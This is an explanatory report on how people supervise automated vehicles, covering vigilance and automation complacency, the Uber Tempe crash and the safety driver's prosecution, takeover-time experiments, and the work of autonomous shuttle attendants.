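Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied radar operators for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War, had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, about one a second. They had to press a button when the pointer occasionally jumped two steps at once. The test usually lasted two hours, and people missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half-hour, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Radar operators lost about 10 to 15 percent of their efficiency after 30 minutes, and the air force shortened their shifts.

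A related problem is automation complacency, where people monitor an automated system less carefully because it usually works. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. The vigilance decrement comes from time spent on the task, whereas complacency depends largely on how reliable the automation is. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so making the automation more reliable can make its supervisor less likely to notice when it fails.

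Part of the reason is that it is rational to doubt a rare event. Suppose a driver sees something that might mean the automation has failed. Taking over is worthwhile when

L > (F/M) · (1 − p)/p

where L is how many times more likely the driver is to see this if the automation has failed than if it is working, p is the probability of failure in situations of this kind, F is the harm from intervening needlessly and M is the harm from missing a real failure. If M is 50 times F and the automation fails in 1 such situation in 100, the evidence needs to be only about twice as likely under a failure. If it fails in 1 in 10,000, the evidence needs to be about 200 times as likely. The numbers are invented, but they show why even an attentive driver waits longer when failures are rare. The clearest evidence is that the car has not slowed down, and by then most of the time to react has gone.

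A driver can also feel sure that a car is safe long before there is enough evidence for it. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, a total of about 820 miles (1,300 km). Even if none of those trips had needed an emergency takeover, the true rate could still have been as high as one every 270 miles (440 km), using the standard 95 percent upper limit.

The vigilance decrement does not explain Vasquez's behaviour, because her longest look down, which lasted 26.5 seconds, came only about 15 minutes after the car reached the public road. Complacency fits better, and the NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect" of it. But the NTSB also described that long look as deliberate, whereas Mackworth's volunteers were trying to do the task. Automation made it possible to look away for that long without immediate consequences. In an ordinary car at 45 mph, a driver who did so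 would travel more than 500 metres and probably leave the lane.

### The second operator and the unwatched cameras

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other sat beside them and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, gave both jobs to the driver and used the spare staff to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

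The NTSB concluded that by cutting the crew from two operators to one, Uber had removed a layer of protection and given the remaining driver more to do. A second operator busy with a laptop might not have seen Herzberg in time. That person would probably have mattered more as a deterrent, because few people would stream a television programme at work next to a colleague who could report them.

Uber also had a camera pointing at the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. With so few checks, the real number of offenders was probably much higher. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

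When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

The chime alone might have saved Herzberg if it had sounded soon enough after Vasquez looked down. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, and the brakes had to take hold at least 1.1 seconds before it for the car to stop. A chime after 3 seconds would have left her 1.9 seconds to look up, understand and brake, but a chime after 5 seconds would have come too late. In the last 3 minutes alone, seven of her looks down lasted at least 3 seconds. If a supervisor had received a report of such a pattern on an earlier trip, the supervisor could have taken her off the road before the crash.

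### Would an attendant do better?

Shuttle attendants have some advantages over Vasquez. They intervene often, so they have less reason to think the automation works without them. Passengers can also see them, which makes it harder to watch television on duty, but looking after passengers takes attention from the road too.

Frequent interventions protect against complacency less than they seem to, because most happen after the shuttle has already stopped. An attendant who steers round ten parked cars a day gets plenty of practice with the controller, but not at noticing when the shuttle has failed to detect a person, which may hardly ever happen. A shuttle that stops for leaves and exhaust fumes may even encourage complacency about such failures, since it is natural to assume that it will also stop for a pedestrian.

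If the attendant looks away for 5 seconds, a shuttle at 18 km/h travels 25 metres, compared with about 100 metres for the car in Tempe. But people walk much closer to shuttles, and if a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, an attendant who is looking at a phone or answering a passenger may not have time to react.

Uber's camera system would need changes before it could work on a shuttle. A safety driver should mostly look forward, but an attendant also has to look left, right and behind, so a chime that sounded at every look away from the front would go off even when the attendant was doing the job properly. The place-by-place glance checks that Ahlström and colleagues made in Linköping are a better starting point, and a company could use them for regular coaching because its shuttles pass the same places all day. The Linköping attendants often failed to look where they should even though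 they knew they were wearing the glasses, so attendants who are not being recorded may well miss more.

A second attendant would help most if one watched the road while the other dealt with passengers. Having two people aboard is not enough by itself, since the bus that hit a wall in Kinosaki in 2026 had two crew. Paying two people to supervise an 11-seat vehicle also makes the service very hard to afford. Swapping attendants at the terminus every half-hour is cheaper if several shuttles share a pool of staff, and it follows more directly from Mackworth's findings.

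### The prosecution of the safety driver

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Scripps News reported that the charge carried a minimum of one year in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The court could reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

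Uber settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. They cannot, but Vasquez needed to respond instantly only because she had looked away for 5 of the last 6 seconds. The article also classes the car as Level 3, at which drivers may stop watching until the system prompts them to take over, while the NTSB describes it as intended for Level 4. Her duties depended little on either label, because the system was an unfinished prototype and Uber's procedures required her to watch the road throughout.

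### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) offers a broader criticism of blaming the driver. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had limited control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Early news reports blamed the operators, although the control room gave them no direct reading of a critical water level.

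Elish applies the idea to Tempe, writing before the NTSB's final report and the criminal charge. She points out that within days of the crash, the city's police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. She also questions whether Uber should have given anyone the job of sitting idle and then taking over in an emergency.

Vasquez, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, could arguably have prevented the death. She had a clear view of the road, working brakes, training and at least 2 seconds to react. She was streaming a television programme, which broke a rule she knew, and the human tendency for attention to wander after an hour of monitoring doesn't excuse that.

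A reader can accept this reply and still keep much of Elish's argument. Uber, not Vasquez, decided to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking, delay the automation's own braking, remove her colleague and leave the recordings unwatched. Changing any one of those decisions might have saved Herzberg. The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. That division seems fair. Her guilt does not reduce Uber's responsibility, and convicting her does not correct the conditions that Uber created.

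Elish's idea fits the Tokyo attendant better than the Tempe safety driver. Police referred the attendant to prosecutors even though he was watching the road and had no way to steer.

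## Experiments on how long people take to regain control

In well over a hundred experiments, people needed between 2 and 3 seconds on average to take over from automation. By comparison, an attentive driver in Tempe would have had between 1.9 and 2.6 seconds to notice Elaine Herzberg and brake. Nearly all the participants in the experiments sat in a car simulator with a wheel and pedals, so the results need adjusting before they apply to an attendant standing in a shuttle.

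### How a takeover experiment works

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a fairly typical experiment, run at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Participants sat in a simulator while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. They did an n-back task to keep their minds off the road, checking whether each item in a sequence matched the one a set number of places earlier. After 30 to 60 seconds, the car issued a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to take control, because a crash 7 seconds ahead blocked the road. Each participant did this nine times.

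In other experiments, the automation fails without any alert or request to take over, for example by not slowing down for a stopped car, and researchers measure the response time from when the hazard appears. This is closer to what happens when a shuttle's sensors miss a pedestrian, but the response is harder to time because researchers have to decide when somebody could first have noticed the hazard. A few experiments take place on real roads, often in a "Wizard of Oz" vehicle, where a hidden person drives and the participant believes that the car is driving itself.

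Researchers also disagree about when takeover time ends. The international standard defines it as the time from the request to the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two interpretations of "the start of manual driving". Some researchers measure to the first physical sign that the driver is getting ready, such as a hand on the wheel. Others measure to the first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 percent of its travel.

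The newest studies still measure takeover time differently. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) measured the time until the driver pressed a "takeover" button. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) reported two times, one ending at any movement of the wheel or brake and the other at a 2-degree turn. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (2026) adds the time the driver needs to steady the car again.

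How an experiment defines the time to regain control could determine which shuttle control looks better. Pressing the emergency stop once completes the manoeuvre, but the first press on the Navya Arma's controller only switches on manual mode, and the attendant still has to steer. An experiment that stopped timing at the first press would make the controller look as quick as the emergency stop.

### Drivers with no reason to hurry

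Some of the longest times come from people who were under no pressure. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers, who either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. According to the insurance publication Claims Journal, the drivers were 20 to 52 years old, the simulated car was travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a motorway, and the requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, with no emergency.

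The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. When they had been reading, they were slower and their times varied more.

These drivers faced no immediate danger, and a slow one may have finished reading a paragraph before taking over, so the 25-second result doesn't show that an attendant might need that long in an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton were worried about routine handovers being planned using times measured in emergencies. A driver who gets only 7 seconds' notice of an ordinary motorway exit may swerve or brake harshly. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton said designers should allow for the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

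Shuttles have routine handovers too, such as when an attendant drives round a badly parked van. The shuttle is usually stationary by then, so the company can let the attendant take as long as they like.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of takeover times. It covers 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

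The range is so wide partly because the tasks had little in common. In one experiment, people took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a bright red stop sign. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The average was 2.25 seconds when a collision was less than about 8 seconds away or the researchers had told people to respond as fast as possible. It was 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable collision or the collision was at least 15 seconds away. People who have more time use more of it, to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a long takeover time does not show that the driver couldn't have taken over faster.

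Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which is the best way to isolate a cause. On average, people were

- 1.33 seconds slower if they were holding a device such as a phone,
- 1.19 seconds slower if their eyes had been closed (based on only a few studies),
- 0.49 seconds slower if there was other traffic (also few studies),
- 0.29 seconds slower if they were looking at something else without holding it,
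- 0.58 seconds faster if they received a takeover request, and
- 1.00 second faster the second time they had to take over.

The last of these casts some doubt on the overall average. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the recorded responses came from people who knew what was coming. An attendant's first real emergency is more like a participant's first takeover. The averages also leave out people who never responded, which makes the results look better than they should.

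When the analysis compared conditions within the same study, participants took control faster with a request than without one. The average across all the studies was shorter without a request (2.40 seconds) than with one (2.75 seconds), but studies that leave out the request tend to test Level 2 systems, where participants are already supposed to be watching the road.

People may take control faster in real vehicles than in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, with averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds and an overall average of 1.14 seconds. If the drivers were mostly trained test drivers, as seems likely, they resemble shuttle attendants more closely than student volunteers do, but they had a wheel and pedals, which shuttle attendants may not have.

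### Braking with a handheld controller

One experiment used a vehicle much closer to a shuttle. In *Influence of conventional driving habits on takeover performance in joystick-controlled autonomous vehicles*, He, Liu and colleagues (2024) put 89 young people in a Dongfeng Sharing-VAN, a small Chinese vehicle with two rows of passenger seats and no driver's seat. It drove itself round a university campus at less than 10 km/h. The "joystick" was a handheld device much like a game controller, with a brake button at the top left, an accelerator button at the top right and letter buttons for the gears. All participants practised with it beforehand.

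In the first task, a researcher told the participant to take over. The participant pressed the brake, waited for the van to stop, put it in drive, moved forward and then handed control back. The average times were

- 1.78 seconds from the command to the first press, with a range of 0.14 to 4.03,
- 1.25 seconds more until the van stopped, and
- 3.71 seconds more until the participant selected drive.

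The fastest response took 0.14 seconds, which is too short for anyone to hear and understand a spoken command. That person probably guessed that the command was coming, and others may have too.

The three averages add up to 6.7 seconds from the command until the participant was ready to drive off. The Las Vegas attendant had 11 seconds between pressing the stop button and the impact. If he had been holding the controller and the shuttle had released its brakes quickly, he might have had time to begin reversing, with about 4 seconds to check behind and move. He might have been slower than the campus participants, who were taking part in a rehearsed exercise, but they had less reason to hurry because no truck was coming towards them.

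An experiment by He and colleagues compared three groups, all using the same controller. People without a driving licence finished the whole task in 8.4 seconds on average, experienced drivers in 11.1 and new drivers in 12.2. Experienced drivers were the slowest to make the first press, at 2.23 seconds, compared with 1.53 for people without a licence. Nobody used a steering wheel, so the experiment does not show whether a joystick is slower than one.

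He and colleagues think that habits from ordinary driving interfered. That is plausible, since experienced drivers may reach for a pedal out of habit, but they may also have checked the road more carefully before acting. Repeating the task with a wheel and pedals would help to separate these explanations. If He and colleagues are right, the Linköping attendants' bus licences did not help them use a game controller, and may even have slowed them down at first.

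The second task tested how well participants braked. They had to stop the van before it reached a plastic barrier, without being told when to brake. They stopped 4.5 metres short on average, with distances ranging from 0.7 to 20 metres. At 10 km/h, the van covers 0.7 metres in a quarter of a second. Peak deceleration averaged 2.9 m/s² and reached almost 5 m/s², above the roughly 1.5 m/s² at which a rigid standing passenger topples. The groups differed little on either measure. He and colleagues did not measure steering accuracy.

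Large, Banks and colleagues also removed the wheel and pedals, this time from a simulator, and gave a centrally mounted joystick to 20 people, half of whom were drivers. Their experiment likewise compared groups of people rather than types of control.

### Why the slow responses matter most

A collision depends on whether one particular response takes longer than the time budget, which is hard to judge from the average. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times usually have a long tail, with most people responding fairly quickly and a few taking far longer. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so whatever slows people down in general tends to slow the slowest even more.

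In the controller experiment, the first press took 1.78 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.96 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for reaction times, 1 response in 20 would take longer than about 3.6 seconds. When a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 18 km/h, the attendant has about 3.2 seconds to respond. The average response is well within that time, but about 8 percent of responses would be too late. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, about 70 percent would be too late.

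The table shows how far a shuttle at 18 km/h travels before braking starts. Braking at 3 m/s² would then add about 4 metres.

| Response | Delay | Distance travelled | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a red stop sign, average | 0.87 s | 4.4 m | Zhang and colleagues |
| First press on a handheld controller, average | 1.78 s | 8.9 m | He and colleagues |
| Urgent takeover, average of studies | 2.25 s | 11.3 m | Zhang and colleagues |
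| Any takeover, average of studies | 2.72 s | 13.6 m | Zhang and colleagues |
| First press on a handheld controller, slowest | 4.03 s | 20.2 m | He and colleagues |
| Takeover without time pressure, slowest | 25.7 s | 128.5 m | Claims Journal |

Engineers sometimes trust the average too much. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 study, cites an average of about 2.72 seconds and describes it as the minimum a driver generally needs to regain control safely. A system that allowed exactly that long would give too little time to anyone slower than average.

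In the same study's road tests, two production cars issued a takeover request only 0.47 and 0.56 seconds before they left their lane. The fastest average takeover time in the 129 studies was 0.69 seconds, so a driver who waited for the request would have had almost no chance of taking over in time. Drivers still had to watch the road.

Experiments usually give people several seconds to take over. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (2025), drivers had 4 or 5 seconds at speeds of 60 to 100 km/h, and in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026), drivers had 5 seconds. An attendant whose shuttle is heading for a parked car 40 metres away also has several seconds. But a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead leaves the attendant about 1.2 seconds. Takeover experiments rarely test times that short, probably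 because most participants would fail.

### A quick response can be the wrong one

Several studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues found that people under pressure responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. Making the first input and choosing the right manoeuvre seem to be partly separate abilities. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the situation were quicker to look at the road and press the mode switch, but awareness explained much less about how soon they deliberately took control.

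Regaining full awareness takes longer still. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, cites road research in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a takeover before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal driving. A shuttle at 18 km/h covers 75 metres in that time. An attendant who has just looked up from a conversation may press a button within 2 seconds and still not know about a cyclist behind the shuttle. This matters a great deal if the attendant needs to reverse, though hardly at all for an emergency stop on a quiet street.

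In ordinary driving, the danger can keep growing after a person takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers in cars with Level 2 systems, most of them in North America. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of those cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower minimum in the 5 seconds after the switch-off than in the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

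This doesn't mean that the drivers braked badly. If d is the gap, u the closing speed and a the rate at which braking reduces that speed, the time to collision begins to rise only when

a > u²/d

That is twice u²/(2d), the braking needed to avoid contact. If a driver brakes steadily and just hard enough, the time to collision falls throughout the braking. But the finding does show that the moment when the automation switches off is a poor end point for measuring response time, because the driver's braking may still be building up. It can also be a poor starting point, because in 65.6 percent of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged. A shuttle company that takes response times from its logs could make both mistakes.

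An attendant who presses the emergency stop does not have to judge how hard to brake, but every press subjects the passengers to the full force of the stop.

People may also decide not to act. *Do you trust me?* tested 34 drivers in a car that suddenly braked or swerved by itself to avoid something. About a third reached for the steering wheel, but only two intervened. Leaving the car alone was reasonable if it was avoiding a real obstacle. The crew in Kinosaki may have reasoned the same way before their bus hit the wall.

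### No experiment has timed a standing attendant

No published experiment appears to have measured how long a standing attendant takes to stop a shuttle, or how long anyone takes to reach the emergency stop on its wall. He et al. had a safety officer beside an emergency brake button on every run but timed only the participants.

Shuttle researchers have mostly studied passengers. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform for Research*, published in October 2026, describes three earlier projects about passengers on shuttles with an attendant aboard and top speeds of 18 to 25 km/h. One of the projects recorded passengers' brain signals. In a 2022 policy brief, Carnegie Mellon University researchers urged the US transport department to study what happens when transit staff stop driving and instead supervise and take over in emergencies.

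One trial suggests that experience helps. According to *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024), attendants gradually learned where their shuttle tended to malfunction and took manual control before it did. The manufacturer refused to release its operating data, so there are no takeover times for this trial. Eight Dutch driving assessors behaved similarly when Bazilinskyy and colleagues put them in a Wizard of Oz car in real traffic jams. They took over 43 times without any request, often because they saw a conflict coming.

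The best evidence about stop buttons comes from work with robots. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes dancers moving alongside robot arms while a colleague kept a hand over a red stop button. When one arm came close to a dancer's thigh, the colleague pressed the button and the robot stopped. She said afterwards that she had not been sure she had pressed it properly and had worried about interrupting the dancer. This is one person's experience, but she hesitated even though she was watching intently, with her hand in position and nothing else to do. Attendants should practise pressing the real button in a moving shuttle until they know how it feels.

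*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people avoid emergency stops because restarting the system is slow and costly, and proposes a second button that only pauses the automation. Toyota's attendants in Tokyo needed a specialist to restart a halted shuttle, so they had a good reason to choose the gentler SLOW DOWN button. A pause button that stopped the shuttle firmly but let the attendant restart it would remove that reason. The paper also proposes letting the system resume by itself after a set time, which is a bad idea for a shuttle because a pedestrian may still be in front of it.

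### What carries over to shuttles

Zhang and colleagues also combined their results in a statistical model, which allows a rough estimate for an attendant. It predicts the natural logarithm of the average takeover time, T. For somebody who is supervising a Level 2 system with empty hands and eyes on the road, and who receives no request in an urgent situation with other road users nearby,

ln T = 1.062 − 0.466 + 0.182 = 0.778

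The first number is the model's starting value, the second is the effect of urgency and the third is the effect of the other road users. This gives a T of about 2.2 seconds, and a shuttle at 18 km/h travels 11 metres in that time. If the attendant is looking at a phone in their hand, the model adds 0.098 and 0.231, and T rises to 3.0 seconds, or 15 metres. Including braking, the shuttle needs about 15 metres to stop in the first case and 19 in the second.

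These estimates could be too high for an attendant whose hand is beside the stop button. Pressing it takes one movement and no decision between braking and steering, much like the task in the stop-sign experiment, where the average was 0.87 seconds. Training should also help, although the 1-second gain from a second takeover came from people who had just done their first. An attendant who last practiced six months ago would probably keep less of that gain.

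The estimates are almost certainly too low for an attendant who is away from the controls, because the drivers in the model were sitting within reach of the wheel and pedals. An attendant who has to take one step of about a metre to reach the button loses most of a second, during which the shuttle travels roughly 4 more metres. Someone who is holding a rail for balance, or helping with a wheelchair, has to let go first. According to *Highly automated driving*, a study of attention in takeovers, getting one's attention back is harder than moving the controls. That may be true in a car, where the controls are familiar and always in the same place, but it is less convincing for a controller that could be hanging round the attendant's neck or lying on a seat.

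Passengers' questions may do less harm than expected if the attendant keeps watching the road while answering. Zhang and colleagues found that looking elsewhere and holding things affected takeover time, but they found no clear effect from listening or from mentally demanding tasks. Liang and colleagues conclude from the evidence that demanding tasks do slow people down. Both would presumably agree that turning round to face the passenger is a mistake, so a company could tell attendants not to do this while the shuttle is moving.

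Because the shuttle is slow, it travels less far during each second of delay. This helps when the hazard is visible from a distance, such as a parked car that the sensors have missed. But the shuttle still travels 11 metres during an average urgent response, which is too far to stop for a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead.

Measuring attendants directly would be better than adjusting figures from cars. On a closed track, a dummy could move into the shuttle's path without warning while a passenger was asking the attendant a question. Researchers would time when the attendant pressed the button and when the shuttle began to brake, and repeat the test with the handheld controller. Because an attendant can be surprised only once, they would need first attempts from 59 attendants to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one response from the slowest 1 in 20 (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05).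 The Linköping service had eight attendants, so several companies would have to take part.

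## What attendants do on an ordinary shift

Attendants intervene many times an hour, mostly to get a stationary shuttle moving or to steer it around something. Schrank and colleagues describe this work in detail at the three Hamburg services. They interviewed nine attendants in October 2021, three from each service, and also used an earlier study in which researchers rode along on 32 trips. This sample is too small to describe attendants in general, but it shows what the job involved in three quite different vehicles.

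### Three workstations

The HEAT service ran two shuttles on a 1.8 km loop through Hamburg's HafenCity at up to 25 km/h. The engineering company IAV built the shuttles for the service. The attendant worked at a fixed console facing the front window, with an emergency button at the top and a joystick at the bottom. A central screen showed video from the front and rear, and two outer screens replaced the side mirrors. The controls were always in the same place, which helps in an emergency if the attendant is at the console.

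RealLabHH carried passengers on demand through Bergedorf, a suburb of narrow cobbled streets, in three EasyMile shuttles at up to 18 km/h. The attendant wore a control panel with a joystick around the neck. The rest of the equipment was spread across the cabin. An overhead screen showed the view from the front camera, and the attendant used a touch display beside the door to give the shuttle permission to proceed.

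TaBuLa ran two Navya shuttles, also at 18 km/h, in the old town of Lauenburg, where the streets are steep and have sharp turns. The attendant steered with an Xbox controller worn round the neck. A main screen showed the map, the planned path, the sensor readings and any faults. Some other functions were on a black box with labels so small that attendants could barely read them.

A controller worn around the neck is always within reach, unlike the one in storage in Las Vegas, but the attendant may still have to use another control first. Schrank and colleagues recommend putting the takeover button next to the joystick. They also suspect that the RealLabHH panel was heavy enough to strain the neck and shoulders. Such strain could tempt an attendant to take it off.

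### What happened on 32 rides

| | HEAT | RealLabHH | TaBuLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides observed | 17 | 11 | 4 |
| Events recorded | 101 | 146 | 43 |
| Share of time in automated mode | 51.06% | 61.42% | 80.53% |
| Share of time in manual mode | 17.78% | 6.37% | 12.37% |
| Manual interventions per hour | 6.43 | 30.00 | 22.74 |
| Share of events that were time-critical | 10.00% | 15.17% | 6.98% |
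| Average danger to safety, from 1 to 5 | 1.60 | 1.93 | 1.65 |

The shuttles were stationary for the rest of the time.

The attendants' interventions differed across the three vehicles, so ranking the vehicles by intervention rate would be a mistake. At RealLabHH, attendants often just gave the shuttle clearance to enter a junction or roundabout. At HEAT, they typically had to drive round a badly parked vehicle by hand, because the shuttle could not leave its mapped path. The time in manual mode divided by the number of interventions is about 100 seconds at HEAT, 20 at TaBuLa and 8 at RealLabHH. These figures are only a rough guide, since giving clearance need not involve any manual driving.

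HEAT's attendants intervened least often but drove by hand the most. They also reported the greatest mental effort, 79 on a scale from 0 to 150, compared with 55 at the other two services. Their route ran through a district full of pedestrians, cyclists and tourists, and watching them takes effort even when the attendant doesn't intervene.

The time-critical events are the closest thing to emergencies in these data. The percentages correspond to 10 events at HEAT, 22 at RealLabHH and 3 at TaBuLa, in about 10 hours of riding in total. At RealLabHH, that is one every 9 or 10 minutes. The service could hardly have continued if each had been a narrow escape, and the low average danger ratings suggest that most were not. An attendant may have needed to act quickly just to avoid holding up a line of cars. A few events could still have been dangerous despite the low averages.

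Schrank, Kettwich and colleagues first presented these observations in a 2022 conference poster, *Highly automated yet highly controlled*. The 2024 paper by Schrank and colleagues shows that attendants sometimes had to act quickly, but it does not define "time-critical" or report how these events ended. Even if all 35 ended harmlessly, the attendants' true failure rate in such events could be as high as 8 percent (the 95 percent upper confidence limit). At the rate such events occurred in RealLabHH, that would mean a failure about every two hours.

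### Why routine interventions are poor practice for emergencies

An attendant who intervenes 30 times an hour gets a lot of practice, but much of it is in getting a stationary shuttle to move, whereas an emergency usually requires stopping a moving one. Driving the shuttle round a parked car is better preparation, at least for moving a stalled shuttle off a junction, because the attendant learns how wide the shuttle is and how sharply it turns.

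An attendant can create an emergency by giving the shuttle clearance without noticing an approaching car. The Linköping route included a right turn where the shuttle had to give way. Ahlström and colleagues found that attendants failed to look left there on 22 percent of passes early in the shift and 38 percent late in it. Traffic in Sweden drives on the right, so a right-turning shuttle is most likely to meet cars coming from the left. The attendants may have seen some of these cars out of the corner of the eye. They also spent about 10 percent of their time at this turn looking at the shuttle's display, probably because they used it to confirm that the shuttle could continue.

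At such junctions in Linköping, the EasyMile shuttle had to stop before the attendant could approve the exit, whereas the Navya shuttle stopped only if it detected something nearby. An inattentive attendant therefore delays the EasyMile, but the Navya may pull out in front of a car that both the sensors and the attendant have missed.

The EasyMile rule is safer but requires far more button presses. This may partly explain why RealLabHH, which also used EasyMile shuttles, had the highest intervention rate. A company that wants to show off its automation could easily reduce interventions by removing these stops, but this would make the service more dangerous. Attendants who press the button often can also start to do it out of habit. Schrank and colleagues suggest placing the button so that attendants face the traffic they have to check, which would help them look before they press.

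### Standing, turning and reaching

The nine Hamburg attendants made 41 comments about the physical layout of their workplace, and 40 were negative. The complaints came from all three services, even though their vehicles and controls differed.

None of the shuttles had a proper seat for the attendant. A TaBuLa attendant explained that attendants could see less of the traffic when sitting, but standing made their legs ache. A RealLabHH attendant said that standing did not guarantee a good view either, and compared the constant turning between devices to a ballet performance. At HEAT, attendants had to bend over the console, and one had to stretch to reach the turn-signal buttons.

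These problems affect safety as well as comfort. An attendant who turns towards the door to give clearance is looking away from the road just as the shuttle is about to move. One who has been standing for hours will lean or shift position, and may end up further from the controls. Schrank and colleagues did not measure reaction times, so nobody knows how much the layouts slow attendants' reactions.

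One TaBuLa attendant often hit the emergency call button by accident with an elbow or shoulder. Moving the button further away would prevent false calls but make it slower to reach. Requiring a two-second press is a better solution, because help takes minutes to arrive anyway. An emergency stop, however, has to work at the first touch, so it should be within easy reach but shaped or recessed to keep an elbow from pressing it.

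Attendants in the United States had similar difficulties. For *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, Fox and Martelaro (2025) watched and interviewed attendants in several cities. The seats gave poor support, and attendants had to keep twisting round to see. They also had to raise their arms to use the display, which made them less accurate. At one site with complex traffic, attendants described the work as mentally and physically tiring. In a Detroit-area trial described in *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations*, the attendant sat on a spare seat without a backrest, and the display was above head height.

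Fox and Martelaro also found that the emergency call button connected to a support centre overseas instead of the local monitoring team. The local staff sometimes had more than ten windows open, and urgent alerts appeared silently in just one of them. An attendant who calls for help after a collision could lose time explaining to the overseas staff where the shuttle is.

The Canadian part of their study tested collision warnings on ordinary city buses. Drivers often missed the visual warning because of where the panel was, and relied on a sound that came later. Shuttle attendants turn round even more than bus drivers do. An audible warning reaches them whichever way they are facing, but it should start as early as the visual one. The tests used speeds of no more than 20 km/h and a single dummy pedestrian. Drivers considered this unrealistic for a city bus, but the speed is about right for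 a shuttle.

### Knowing what the shuttle is doing

The TaBuLa attendants found the state of their system much clearer than the others did. They also trusted their workstation more (4.17 out of 5, compared with 2.69 at HEAT and 2.63 at RealLabHH). All three gave the top score to every part of the main screen.

Either a good screen or the attendants' experience could explain this. The TaBuLa attendants had been in the job for 29 months on average, compared with 8 at HEAT and 6 at RealLabHH. One attendant told Schrank and colleagues that learning the system had taken three months. People who have used a screen for more than two years may find it clear even if it would confuse a newcomer. Three people at each service are too few to separate the two explanations. Testing new attendants on all three screens would do so.

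RealLabHH's attendants rated their two sensor displays only 2.67 out of 5, but gave a 4 to a simple wide-angle camera that showed the road directly in front of the shuttle. They apparently valued seeing into a blind spot more than seeing what the sensors had measured.

A display of what the shuttle has detected is still useful. Ahlström and colleagues observed that it let attendants in Linköping anticipate hard braking and slow the shuttle gently beforehand. It could also reveal a missed hazard. An attendant who sees a pedestrian on the road but not on the screen has a warning several seconds before the shuttle fails to brake. But the attendant can't look for pedestrians while checking the screen. Projecting the detections onto the windscreen would solve this for the view ahead.

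### Passengers, phones and tiredness

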